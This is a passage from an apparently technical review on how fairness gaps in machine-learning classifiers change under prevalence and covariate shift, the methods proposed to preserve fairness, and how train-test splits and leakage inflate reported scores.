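Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(p₀′ − p₀) × D₀ = (p₁′ − p₁) × D₁

If only group 0 changes, the right-hand side is zero, and parity survives only if D₀ is zero too, meaning that the classifier is useless for that group. If both groups change and the classifier is informative for both, the changes must satisfy

(p₀′ − p₀) / (p₁′ − p₁) = (TPR₁ − FPR₁) / (TPR₀ − FPR₀)

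This exception is possible but would be a coincidence. Suppose group 0 has a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 20% and a prevalence of 30%, and group 1 has 56%, 26% and 40%. The classifier marks 38% of each group positive. Since D, the TPR minus the FPR, is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, prevalence in group 1 must change by twice as many points for the rates of positive predictions to stay equal. A rise of 10 points in group 0 and 20 in group 1 brings both rates to 44%.

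For predictive parity, Asiaee and Aryan derive a nonlinear condition on the prevalences. It is easiest to see by rearranging Chouldechova's equation in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × (TPR / FPR)

TPR/FPR is fixed in each group, so predictive parity can hold both before and after the shift only if the odds p/(1 − p) change by the same factor in both groups. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the odds rose from 0.43 to 1 in one group and stayed at 0.43 in the other. Under the same formula, small changes in prevalence matter when a condition is rare. With the same TPR and FPR, a rise from 1% to 3% raises the PPV from 4% to 11%.

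Since TPR and FPR stay fixed, one can also estimate a group's new prevalence from unlabelled target data. If the classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% and now marks 50% of a group positive, the group's prevalence must be (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 50%, which also determines its new PPV and accuracy. These estimates are sensitive to error for weak classifiers, because the formula divides by the difference between TPR and FPR. With a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 40%, an error of 1 point in the share marked positive becomes an error of 10 points in the prevalence. Asiaee and Aryan build a correction algorithm on such estimates.

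Their experiments agree with the formulas. On simulated data, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 3 points while the demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to more than 20. They also resampled Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, with men and women as the groups. An unadjusted classifier had a demographic parity gap of 15 points when the prevalences were 20% and 25%, and 22 points when they were 8% and 45%. But resampling within each combination of group and label forces the theorem's assumption to hold, so the experiments confirm the algebra but don't show that real populations shift this way.

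Equalized odds can also protect overall accuracy. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) consider tasks in which the label causes the features, as pneumonia causes shadows on a chest X-ray. One hospital may see more pneumonia in men and another more in women. Makar and D'Amour prove that if a classifier's scores have the same distribution in both groups given the true label, its average loss is the same in both hospitals, provided that overall prevalence is also the same. This is because the average loss among the sick is a weighted average of the losses for sick men and sick women. If those losses are equal, changing the weights doesn't change the average, and the same applies to the healthy.

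Equal TPR and FPR across groups are enough to keep accuracy constant when prevalence changes within groups but not overall. The invented clinic's classifier has an accuracy of 87% when its two age groups are the same size and 30% of all patients are ill. Its accuracy would still be 87% if the disease became more common among the young and less common among the old, as long as the total stayed at 30%. This weakens the usual complaint that fairness constraints reduce accuracy, because a constraint that lowers accuracy slightly in the source may prevent a larger loss in a target where the disease affects different groups.

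Makar and D'Amour also prove a converse, that the best classifier among those whose loss does not vary in this way satisfies the same fairness condition. This result requires the disease to look much the same in both groups. They consider this plausible for pneumonia in men and women, but not for heart conditions in children and adults, whose electrocardiograms look very different.

### When the mix of cases changes

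Covariate shift can have the opposite effect to prevalence shift: it can break equalized odds while preserving demographic parity. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients from each of two groups. The disease is present in 90% of patients with severe signs, 50% of those with mild signs and none of those without signs. The classifier marks 90% of patients with severe signs and 50% of those with mild signs as positive, whether or not they are ill, so these are also its true positive rates for the two categories.

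A health campaign then persuades people in one group to come in earlier, when their signs are milder. A patient with given signs is as likely to be ill as before, so this is a covariate shift.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with severe signs | 2,000 | 800 |
| Patients with mild signs | 3,600 | 5,760 |
| Patients without signs | 4,400 | 3,440 |
| Ill patients | 3,600 | 3,600 |
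| Patients marked positive | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Ill patients marked positive | 2,520 | 2,088 |
| TPR | 70% | 58% |
| FPR | 17% | 24% |

Half of the ill patients had severe signs before the campaign, and a fifth have them after it. The TPR falls from 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The other group's TPR stays at 0.70, so the two groups now differ by 12 percentage points. The prevalence and the rate of positive predictions both remain at 36%, so monitoring them would not reveal the change.

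Demographic parity holds here only because the numbers happen to balance. The group's inputs have changed, so V ⊥ S | A fails, yet the gap stays at zero, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. If the campaign had attracted more people with mild signs without reducing the number with severe ones, demographic parity would have failed too.

Calibration can survive a covariate shift that breaks equalized odds. If the clinic reported a score of 0.9 for severe signs, 0.5 for mild signs and 0 for none, those scores would be as correct after the campaign as before it. A prevalence shift would make them wrong, because the same signs would then mean a different chance of illness.

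### Bounds on the worst case

When a gap can change, a developer may still be able to limit how large it becomes. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, assume a cap on how far each group's distribution moves, and bound the largest gap that any shift within the cap could produce. For demographic parity between two groups under prevalence shift, the bound is

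Target gap ≤ source gap + B₀ × |TPR₀ − FPR₀| + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁|

where B₀ and B₁ are the largest changes in prevalence that the developer considers possible. In the example where one group's prevalence rises from 30% to 50%, B is 0.2 for that group and 0 for the other. The bound is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, exactly the gap that opens.

If both prevalences could change by up to 20 points, the bound would be 24 points. The gap reaches that size if one prevalence rises to 50% and the other falls to 10%, but it is zero if both rise to 50%. The bound is therefore most useful when the prevalences may move in opposite directions, and too pessimistic when they are likely to move together.

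It is also larger for a classifier that separates positives from negatives better, which Chen and colleagues describe as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees of fairness. A coin toss satisfies demographic parity under any prevalence shift, but it does not separate positives from negatives at all.

For covariate shift, their bound uses the importance weight w, computed separately within each group. If r is the group's rate of positive predictions in the source, then

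Target gap ≤ source gap + √[r₀(1 − r₀) × Var(w₀)] + √[r₁(1 − r₁) × Var(w₁)]

The proof uses the fact that the change in a group's rate equals the covariance between its weights and its predictions. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no prediction is √[r(1 − r)]. The bound is therefore most sensitive to shift when the classifier marks about half of a group positive.

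The bound can be very loose. In the group that the health campaign affects, the weights are 0.4 for severe signs, 1.6 for mild signs and 0.78 for no signs, with a variance of 0.22. Since r is 0.36, the bound allows a demographic parity gap of 23 points, but the actual gap stays at zero.

Chen and colleagues also bound the TPR gap under covariate shift. If each group's TPR lies in a known range, the gap is largest when one group is at the bottom of its range and the other is at the top. For example, ranges of 55–75% and 65–80% allow a gap of up to 25 points. The paper derives such ranges from a limit on how far each group's feature distribution can shift, but the resulting formula is hard to interpret.

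All these bounds need information that the source data cannot provide.

| Bound | What source data provide | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, prevalence shift | The gap, and each group's TPR and FPR | A cap on the change in each group's prevalence |
| Demographic parity, covariate shift | The gap, and each group's rate of positive predictions | A cap on the variance of each group's weights |
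| Equal opportunity, covariate shift | The chance of a positive label for each combination of features, in each group | A cap on the change in each group's features |

Past changes in disease rates might suggest a cap on prevalence, but the guarantee fails if the cap is too low. Unlabelled target data can help estimate the weights.

A developer who expects both covariate shift and prevalence shift cannot simply add the bounds. The bound for prevalence shift uses the source TPR and FPR, and a covariate shift may change both rates before the prevalence changes. Chen and colleagues note that combining the bounds requires information about the intermediate distributions.

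In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) measure shift by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, instead of choosing between covariate and prevalence shift. They compute the largest fairness gap over all distributions within a chosen distance of the data, and give conditions under which the result also holds for the population behind the sample.

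Their distance is infinite if anyone's group or true label changes, so every distribution within a finite distance has the same group sizes and the same prevalence in each group as the data. The method can cover the health campaign, which did not change prevalence, if the chosen distance is large enough to allow 30% of the ill patients to move from severe to mild signs. No finite distance covers the rise in prevalence from 30% to 50%. A certificate of demographic parity from this method therefore gives no guarantee under the prevalence shifts that Asiaee and Aryan analyse.

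### Which shift will occur

Theorems link an assumed shift to its consequences, but they cannot show which shift will occur. As at the clinic's new branch, unlabelled data may fit more than one shift, and those shifts can affect fairness differently. Suppose a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% starts to mark 50% of one group positive instead of 38%. Two possible explanations require opposite responses. If prevalence has risen from 30% to 50%, equalized odds still holds and the PPV has improved to 80%. But if prevalence is still 30% and a new instrument gives higher readings for healthy people in that group, all the additional positive predictions are false, so the FPR has risen to 37% and the PPV has fallen to 48%.

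According to Singh and colleagues, developers can check the condition for demographic parity with unlabelled target data, because it involves only inputs and groups. But they can also use such data to measure the demographic parity gap directly. They cannot test the conditions for equalized odds, TPR and FPR without target labels. Singh and colleagues also show that source data can be enough to determine the target error but not the fairness gap. Their example is a feature measured with a different error in each group.

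Knowledge of the subject can make some shifts more plausible than others. Makar and D'Amour contrast pneumonia, which causes what appears on an X-ray, with cardiovascular disease predicted from environmental risks, where the features help cause the label. It is natural to assume that a disease's prevalence changes while its symptoms stay the same in the X-ray example, but not in the environmental one. Singh and colleagues advise assuming only independences that such knowledge supports well, even if no classifier then has a guarantee.

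Schrouff and colleagues use a small labelled sample from the target to check more directly. They test separately whether the environment affects the groups, the labels and the features, after adjusting for the causes of each. They warn that the tests may miss changes when samples are small, so finding no difference does not establish that a condition holds. When they applied the tests to a dermatology classifier, they found changes in all three, and none of the conditions for its fairness gaps to stay the same held.

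## Methods for keeping a classifier fair after a shift

The theorems on fairness gaps apply to a fixed classifier. A developer who expects a shift to cause a fairness gap can also change the classifier, during training or afterwards. The options depend on how much the developer knows about the target. With source data alone, the developer can require fairness on that data or make the training data more varied. With unlabelled target cases, the developer can adapt the classifier to one particular shift. A developer who has no target cases but can say which shifts are likely can prepare for the worst of them.

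### Requiring fairness on the source

The simplest method is to train as usual but accept only classifiers that satisfy a fairness criterion on the source data. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study when this makes a classifier more accurate on the target data. They assume that only the sizes of the groups change, so each classifier keeps the same error rate within each group.

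Take the classifier that is wrong about 3% of a large group and 23% of a small one. Suppose that requiring equal error rates leads to a different classifier, which is wrong about 8% of each. If the large group makes up a share π of the target, the first classifier has an overall error of 3π + 23(1 − π) percent. This is below 8% when

π > (23 − 8) / (23 − 3) = 75%

In the source, where the large group's share is 90%, the constraint raises the error from 5% to 8%. In a target with groups of equal size, it lowers the error from 13% to 8%. Maity and colleagues prove that, in general, the constraint reduces accuracy whenever the large group's share π exceeds (R₀ − c) / (R₀ − R₁), where R₁ and R₀ are the unconstrained error rates of the large and small groups, and c is the error rate of both groups under the constraint.

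They also ask when the constraint produces the best possible classifier for the target. That classifier must itself satisfy the constraint, but this isn't enough, because other classifiers may satisfy it too, and the source data may favour one that does badly in the target. For equalized odds, it is enough if the source also has the right overall share of positives and differs from the target only in the mix of groups among positives and among negatives. A hospital's records meet this condition if they contain too few sick women and correspondingly too many sick men. If they leave out sick women without adding sick men, the condition fails because the disease looks rarer than it is.

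Maity and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS records of defendants, with four groups defined by sex and race. They trained one classifier with a tight equalized odds constraint and one with a loose constraint. They created the target data by resampling the test data so that the four groups were equal in size and the share of reoffenders did not change. Over 100 repetitions, the tightly constrained classifier was more accurate on the target (65.2% against 63.4%) and less accurate on the source (66.0% against 66.8%). Testing on a random split of the source data would have shown only the loss in accuracy.

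### Using unlabelled target cases

A classifier constrained to satisfy demographic parity on source data cannot be expected to satisfy it on target data when prevalence changes within groups. Asiaee and Aryan therefore propose TAP-GPPS, which resets a trained classifier's thresholds for the target data. The method needs the features and group of each target case but no labels, and it assumes that only the group sizes and the prevalence within each group have changed.

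The method first estimates each group's new prevalence. It can calculate this from the known TPR and FPR and the share of the group that the classifier marks positive. Alternatively, it can use expectation-maximization, which corrects the scores for a guessed prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess barely changes.

The next step corrects each score s for the change in prevalence from p to p′:

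s′ / (1 − s′) = [s / (1 − s)] × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

If prevalence rises from 30% to 50%, the odds increase by a factor of 7/3, and a score of 0.3 becomes 0.5. Finally, the method tries a range of positive prediction rates. For each rate, it finds the threshold in each group that produces that rate. It then keeps the rate with the lowest estimated error.

In a simulation, Asiaee and Aryan trained on two groups with prevalences of 30% and 50%, then swapped the prevalences. The equalized odds gap here is the difference between the groups' true positive rates plus the difference between their false positive rates.

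| Classifier | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 82.7% | 10.6 points | 2.9 points | 14.4 points |
| New thresholds, uncorrected scores | 81.0% | 2.3 points | 14.9 points | 23.5 points |
| TAP-GPPS with expectation-maximization | 81.0% | 2.0 points | 15.2 points | 22.9 points |

Demographic parity lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and made the equalized odds gap about five times as large. Correcting the scores added almost nothing, because the correction multiplies all the odds in a group by the same factor and so leaves the order of the scores unchanged. A threshold that marks the top 40% of the group therefore selects the same people with or without the correction. The correction does help estimate the error in the target without labels.

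TAP-GPPS lowered accuracy more when the prevalences were further apart. On resampled census records with prevalences of 20% and 25%, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 14.9 points to 0.4 and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. With prevalences of 15% and 40%, it reduced the gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. In the simulation, about 500 unlabelled cases per group were enough to bring the gap below 5 points.

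New thresholds can't fix a classifier that fails to recognize the target cases. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) compare two kinds of shift using computer-generated pictures of solid shapes. A classifier trained to be fair on a mixture of small and large objects stayed accurate and fair when the proportions changed, but one trained the same way on only small objects performed poorly when the target contained only large ones.

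An and colleagues use a form of self-training as their remedy. The classifier labels the unlabelled images, from both source and target, and keeps the labels it is highly confident in. It is then trained to give the same labels to altered copies of those images, for example with a different crop or colours. As the classifier improves, it becomes confident about more of the target images. Ordinary self-training can increase unfairness, because the classifier may be confident about many images of one group and few of another. An and colleagues therefore give more weight to groups with few confident labels, where a group is a combination of label and sensitive attribute.

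The method was tested on two collections of face photographs, with UTKFace as the source and FairFace as the target. The task was to classify gender, and the groups were defined by race. The gap below is the average of the gaps for the two true labels.

| Training | Accuracy on target | Equalized odds gap on target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5% | 9.9 points |
| Fairness training on the source only | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
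| Fairness training and ordinary self-training | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
| Fairness training and balanced self-training | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

Fairness training gave an accuracy of 93% and a gap of 2.4 points on the source data, but did not match either figure on the target data. A different combination, which trains the classifier to represent source and target images in similar ways, had a gap of 5.3 points but an accuracy of only 75%.

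Balanced self-training relies on alterations to the input that preserve the label and the group but cover the differences between source and target. When An and colleagues allowed only cropping and flipping, accuracy on the target fell to 77%, although the gap between groups stayed small. Suitable alterations are harder to find for tables of numbers than for photographs, because values such as income and age cannot be cropped or flipped.

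### Preparing for a stated range of shifts

Some developers have no target cases but can say what might change. Worst-group training, also called Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimization), prepares for any change in group sizes. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest, typically by raising that group's weight again and again during training. This protects against every mix of groups, because an average over groups can never exceed the largest of the values averaged:

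largest value of Σ q_g × error_g over all mixes q = largest error_g

Of the two classifiers compared earlier, Group DRO selects the one with accuracies of 94% and 90% over the one with 97% and 77%. The selected classifier is at least 90% accurate whatever the mix of groups, but it is 1.4 points less accurate on the source than the other. An and colleagues point out that methods of this kind assume the target is a reweighted version of the source, so these methods don't protect against a new kind of case.

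Shifty, which Giguere and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a classifier's fairness before releasing it for use. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, the developer supplies either the exact demographic proportions of the target data or a range for each. Shifty trains a candidate on one part of the source data, then uses the other part to compute an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on how unfair the candidate could be on the target data. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the developer's tolerance and otherwise returns no classifier.

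Suppose a clinic wants the TPR to differ by at most 8 points between men and women. The candidate classifier's TPR is 80% for men, 85% for younger women and 65% for elderly women, and the clinic expects between 20% and 50% of its sick female patients to be elderly. The TPR for women is then between 75% and 81%, so the gap is at most 5 points. If the allowance for sampling error is 4 points, the bound rises to 9 points, which exceeds the limit, so Shifty returns no classifier. With more data, the allowance would shrink and the same candidate could pass.

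Buchner, Schutte and colleagues re-ran Shifty's original code in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. They relay the original paper's claim that Shifty's guarantees come without a loss in performance if there is enough training data. Later comparisons have found large losses. Taturyan and colleagues ran Shifty on COMPAS and found an accuracy close to 50%, no better than chance. On the Adult census records, its accuracy was up to 30 percentage points below that of an ordinary classifier.

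Taturyan and colleagues compared it with a method of their own, which builds on their result that demographic parity makes the overall rate of positive predictions independent of the mix of groups. They aim to keep this rate close to a chosen level t, usually the average rate of an ordinary classifier. If Φ(π) is the overall rate when one group has share π, they limit the average squared distance of Φ(π) from t over a range of shares:

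average of (Φ(π) − t)² = variance of Φ(π) + (average of Φ(π) − t)²

The variance is small when the classifier is close to demographic parity. The other term is small when the rate of positive predictions is at the right level, which parity alone does not ensure. For example, a classifier that marks 10% of each group positive satisfies demographic parity but is of little use to a university that has to admit 40% of applicants.

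To build such a classifier, the method draws 30 possible values of the group's share and, for each value, trains one simple classifier on source data reweighted to match it. It then finds the mixture of these classifiers with the lowest estimated error within the limit. Taturyan and colleagues tested the method by predicting income from census data. They trained on California and tested on 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were White.

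| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Largest distance from t in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Fairness constraint on the source | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjustment of a finished classifier | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |
| Distributional stability | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |

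Distributional stability kept the rate closest to t without losing accuracy. It did not have the smallest gap, and on the Adult dataset it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the researchers required a small demographic parity gap.

### Generating more varied training data

A developer who cannot describe the target at all can try to make the training data more varied. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) did this with generated medical images in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to produce new images like those it has seen, to generate images for a given diagnosis and, in some versions, a given sex or hospital. They sampled the same number of images for each sex or hospital while keeping each disease's proportion unchanged. They then trained a classifier on the real and generated images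 together.

For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained both the generator and the classifier on about 201,000 images from the source collection, CheXpert, using no data from the target, ChestX-ray14. In tests on 17,723 target images, the generated images gave a relative increase of 5.2% in average AUC across five conditions and a relative reduction of 44.6% in the AUC gap between the sexes. The 31.7% reduction in the race gap applies only to the source because the target had no race labels.

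Skin images gave the largest improvement. When the training data contained at most 100 images from the less common sex, adding generated images raised the true positive rate for three high-risk skin conditions by 63.5% in relative terms on Australian patients, and shrank the gap between the sexes by a factor of 7.5. Here the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from the target, so the result is weaker evidence about shifts that a developer can't foresee. The sex that was scarce in the training data was the more common one in the Australian data, which made accuracy for that sex especially important.

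Generated images cannot supply information that the generator never learned. Ktena and colleagues warn that if a generator produces wrong images for some combination of disease and group, the classifier may learn to make confident mistakes about those patients.

### When a gap closes because people are served worse

A fairness gap is a difference between groups, so a method can reduce it by making the classifier worse for one or both of them. Philosophers call this levelling down. Suppose the invented clinic wants to move closer to demographic parity and replaces half of its predictions, chosen at random, with a lottery that marks 31% of patients positive. The rates of positive predictions change from 38% and 24% to 34.5% and 27.5%, which halves the gap. But the classifier gets worse for both groups, as the TPR falls from 80% to 55.5% and the FPR rises from 10% to 20.5% in each. The clinic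 misses more than twice as many sick people and raises about twice as many false alarms.

Real methods can tend towards levelling down. The mixtures of Taturyan and colleagues may include a classifier that marks everybody positive and one that marks nobody positive. In one setting on Adult, the mixture gave these two so much weight that accuracy collapsed, until the researchers added classifiers trained on partly reversed labels. Shifty's results in the table also look like levelling down, because a classifier that gives nearly everyone the same answer would have a tiny gap, low accuracy and a rate far from t.

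According to the levelling-down objection, a change that harms some people and benefits no one is not an improvement, even if it makes people more equal. Defenders of fairness constraints can reply that closing a gap often benefits someone. If a university has 100 places, admitting fewer applicants from one group leaves more places for the other. This reply doesn't work for diagnosis, since missing one patient's cancer doesn't help the doctor find another's.

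Maity and colleagues offer a different defence, that a constraint which lowers accuracy in the source may raise it in the target. This defence holds only if the constraint makes the classifier more accurate for at least one group. In the example with error rates of 3% and 23%, suppose the constraint had raised the error rate to 25% in both groups, instead of bringing both to 8%. The critical share would then be negative, (23 − 25) / (23 − 3), and the constraint would reduce accuracy in every possible target.

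Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds gives a company a reason to collect better data on the minority. That argument could justify a temporary loss, depending on how soon the company can get the data and whom the errors harm until then.

Group DRO avoids the problem because it does not require equal error rates. Training can still select any classifier that has them, so if it succeeds, the worst group's error in the source is no higher than the error both groups would have under a parity constraint. The groups' error rates may still differ, which is a drawback for anyone who values equality for its own sake.

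Levelling down is easy to detect if researchers publish the TPR and FPR of every group before and after the change. An and colleagues take a step towards this by reporting how much accuracy varies across combinations of label and group, alongside the equalized odds gap. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has an equalized odds gap of zero, but its accuracy varies as much as possible, from 100% for positives to 0% for negatives.

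### How the choice of test affects the result

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the shift, the data and the rival methods, and each choice can change the outcome. Shifty's accuracy on COMPAS, for example, differed between two comparisons. Taturyan and colleagues measured about 50%, using Shifty's setting for an unknown shift and discarding the runs in which it returned no classifier (up to 5 of 10). *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* measured about 65%, after giving Shifty the exact test distribution and letting it choose among candidates from another fairness method. In both comparisons, the researchers' own method did better than Shifty.

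The measured benefit of generated images also depended heavily on the baseline. On slides of lymph node tissue from a hospital absent from training, Ktena and colleagues' best version was 48.5% more accurate in relative terms than a classifier trained without any altered images. The improvement was 3.2% over a classifier trained on images with randomly altered colours, a technique that needs much less computation.

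The choice of measure can also favour one method. Only distributional stability is designed to keep the rate of positive predictions near t, and the researchers tuned it on the distance from t, so its lead on that measure is unsurprising. Adjusting a finished classifier did slightly better on the demographic parity gap.

Several tests also create shifts that satisfy the assumptions of the method being tested. Maity and colleagues resampled COMPAS so that the share of reoffenders stayed the same, as their theorem requires. Asiaee and Aryan did the same with the census records. They also name two data sets in which prevalence changes over time, COMPAS and a survey of medical spending, but report no results for them. Such tests can show that a method works, and what its drawbacks are, when its assumptions hold.

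The tests on face photographs and chest X-rays are more demanding because the target images came from separate collections and the researchers did not design the shift. But each test covers only one pair of collections, so it gives little indication of how the method would perform after a different shift.

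## Experiments that change only how the data are split

Researchers can measure how much of a test score comes from the split between training and test data by changing only the split and keeping the data set and training procedure fixed. The largest study of this kind is *Which Leakage Types Matter?* by Roth (2026), which covers 2,047 binary classification data sets. These are tabular, mostly from the public repository OpenML, with a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 features.

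For each data set, Roth ran one correct cross-validation and one with a single deliberate mistake. Both runs used the same five folds and random seed, so the difference in AUC between them is due to the mistake. Only some of the mistakes involve the split, so the study also shows how a bad split compares with other causes of inflated scores.

### Four classes of leakage

| Class | The mistake | Example | Average change in AUC |
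|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Preparing the features with statistics from all the data | Rescaling each feature by its average and spread over training and test rows together | At most about 0.005 |
| Selection | Letting test scores guide a choice | Reporting the best of ten models on the test data | +0.040 |
| Memorization | Training on copies of test rows | 10% duplicates, with flexible models | +0.013 to +0.026 |
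| Boundary | Splitting in a way that does not match the intended use | Ignoring time order in 14 data sets with real timestamps | +0.023 |

Estimation leakage has almost no effect because a feature's average and spread barely change when the test rows are included. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that nothing done later can repair the results of a paper that makes this mistake, but Roth's measurements do not support this for ordinary tables. The mistake matters more when the preparation uses the labels. Replacing each category with its share of positives, calculated over all rows, raised the AUC by 0.021. Choosing the most useful features on all the data raised it by 0.001 in typical data sets, but by 0.018 in those with more than one feature per ten rows.

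Only part of the 0.040 figure for selection is inflation. Roth compared the model that scored best of ten on the test data with one picked at random. The best-scoring model wins partly by luck and partly because it is better. To separate the two, Roth also trained the same model with ten different seeds and took the best score, assuming that these models are equally good and differ only by luck. In data sets of about 2,000 rows, luck accounted for roughly 90% of the gain from choosing among models. At 10,000 rows, it accounted for about 10%, and the rest came from real differences between models.

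Decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly, gained most from duplicates. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, gained least.

### Isolating the effect of time

Roth compared random cross-validation with walk-forward evaluation to find out whether ignoring time order inflates scores. Walk-forward evaluation trains on the earliest block of records and tests on the next, then adds that block to the training data and tests on the one after, and so on. The early rounds train on little data, so they would score lower even if nothing changed over time.

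Roth therefore added a size-matched control, which shuffles the records and then trains and tests on blocks of the same sizes as the time-ordered ones. Suppose random cross-validation gives an AUC of 0.90, the shuffled blocks 0.88 and the time-ordered blocks 0.85. Then 0.02 of the difference comes from smaller training sets and 0.03 from splitting by time.

| Data sets | Number | Average effect of time on AUC |
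|---|---|---|
| Real timestamps | 14 | +0.023 |
| Columns that only sound like dates, such as hours worked per week | 23 | +0.002 |
| Currency exchange rates | 92 | −0.006 |

The currency data serve as a null control. In an efficient market, past prices don't help predict the next move, so a sound method should show no advantage from mixing past and future data, and Roth's method showed none. This control is fairly easy to pass, since an unpredictable outcome gives an AUC near 0.5 under any split. The 23 data sets with misleading column names are a more useful check, because a table with a column for weekly hours can have a predictable outcome even if its rows have no order in time.

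The average of 0.023 depends heavily on a few data sets, and only eight of the 14 showed a positive effect. The largest effect was on the credit card fraud data, at 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows, but it was only 0.013 on all 284,000. If the average includes the 0.12, replacing it with 0.013 lowers the average to about 0.015.

### Recognizing a unit instead of predicting

The split matters much more when several records come from the same unit, such as a patient. As with the repeated brain recordings, a classifier can then recognize the unit from its training records instead of predicting its outcome. Korkmaz (2026) notes in *bioLeak* that this risk is especially high when a patient's outcome stays the same across records.

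Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, measured the effect in software. The data cover 32.5 million lines of code from 120 projects, and one task is to predict how soon programmers will remove a line, using only facts available when they added it. Performance is measured by concordance, the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two randomly picked lines is removed first. Like the AUC, concordance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. An early classifier reached an AUC of 0.92, but Gurov did not believe the result and traced it to the split.

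| Rule for separating training and test lines | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| Lines in the same file stay together | 0.83 |
| Lines removed at the same moment stay together | 0.77 |
| Lines added in the same commit stay together | About 0.75 |
| Training lines all come before test lines | 0.72 |

A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together. Suppose a programmer adds an experimental feature in one commit that touches ten files, and the team removes it a month later. A split by file may put five of the files in the training data and five in the test data. All the new lines have the same author and commit size, so the model can learn that lines with this combination disappear within a month, and it will be right about the test lines. But identifying this commit doesn't help the model make predictions about future commits.

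Gurov concludes that whether lines were added together matters more than whether they were removed together, because keeping commits intact brings the score close to the forward result. But the two groupings overlap, since two thirds of the lines that are added in one commit and later removed are removed together. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the two explanations.

The inflation also depends on the outcome being predicted. Concordance was 0.11 lower in the forward test than in the split by file for removal, but only about 0.06 lower for small local edits. The forward concordance of 0.72 for removal was the highest across five starting dates, and the lowest was 0.55.

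Malware detection is an older example. Attackers release many variants of the same program, which researchers group into families. A random split puts at least one member of nearly every family in the training data, but new families keep appearing after a detector is deployed. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this mismatch in *TESSERACT*, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Their main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of PPV and TPR. Marking every app as malicious would give an F1 of 0.18.

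| Test | F1 of DREBIN | F1 of MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

This comparison does not control for training set size, so some of the drop may come from training on one year of apps instead of most of three years' worth. The split also affected the ranking of classifiers. In cross-validation, a neural network and DREBIN did about equally well, but over the two later years the network averaged 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58.

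An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the problem. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and test data, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even though the training apps were older than the test apps. A detector that marked every app as malicious would score 0.95 on that test.

Newer studies report declines ranging from mild to severe. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of an established detector fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013. One of the best had an F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on those from 2018 to 2025. Its AUC fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.82 and 0.84 in the two later periods. The detector still ranked apps fairly well, so much of the drop in F1 probably comes from a threshold that no longer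 suits the newer apps or from a change in the share of malware.

A single time split is not enough to compare detectors, because the result depends on the years chosen. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls this "temporal luck". Across different time splits, DREBIN scored an average of 0.72 and its neural-network version 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.10, so a single split could easily put either one ahead.

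### When another random split gives another answer

A random split can give misleading results even without shift or shared origin, because chance decides who is in the test set. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared methods for making classifiers fairer on several data sets. The results changed with how the data were split into training and test sets, and the researchers concluded that such methods might be more brittle than previously thought.

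Sampling error alone can make the measured TPR gap between groups vary widely from split to split. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 80% in each of two groups, and each group has 40 positive cases in the test set. The measured TPR in each group then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 points, and the gap between the groups has a standard deviation of 8.9 points. One split may show a 9-point gap favouring one group and the next a 9-point gap favouring the other, although the true gap is zero.

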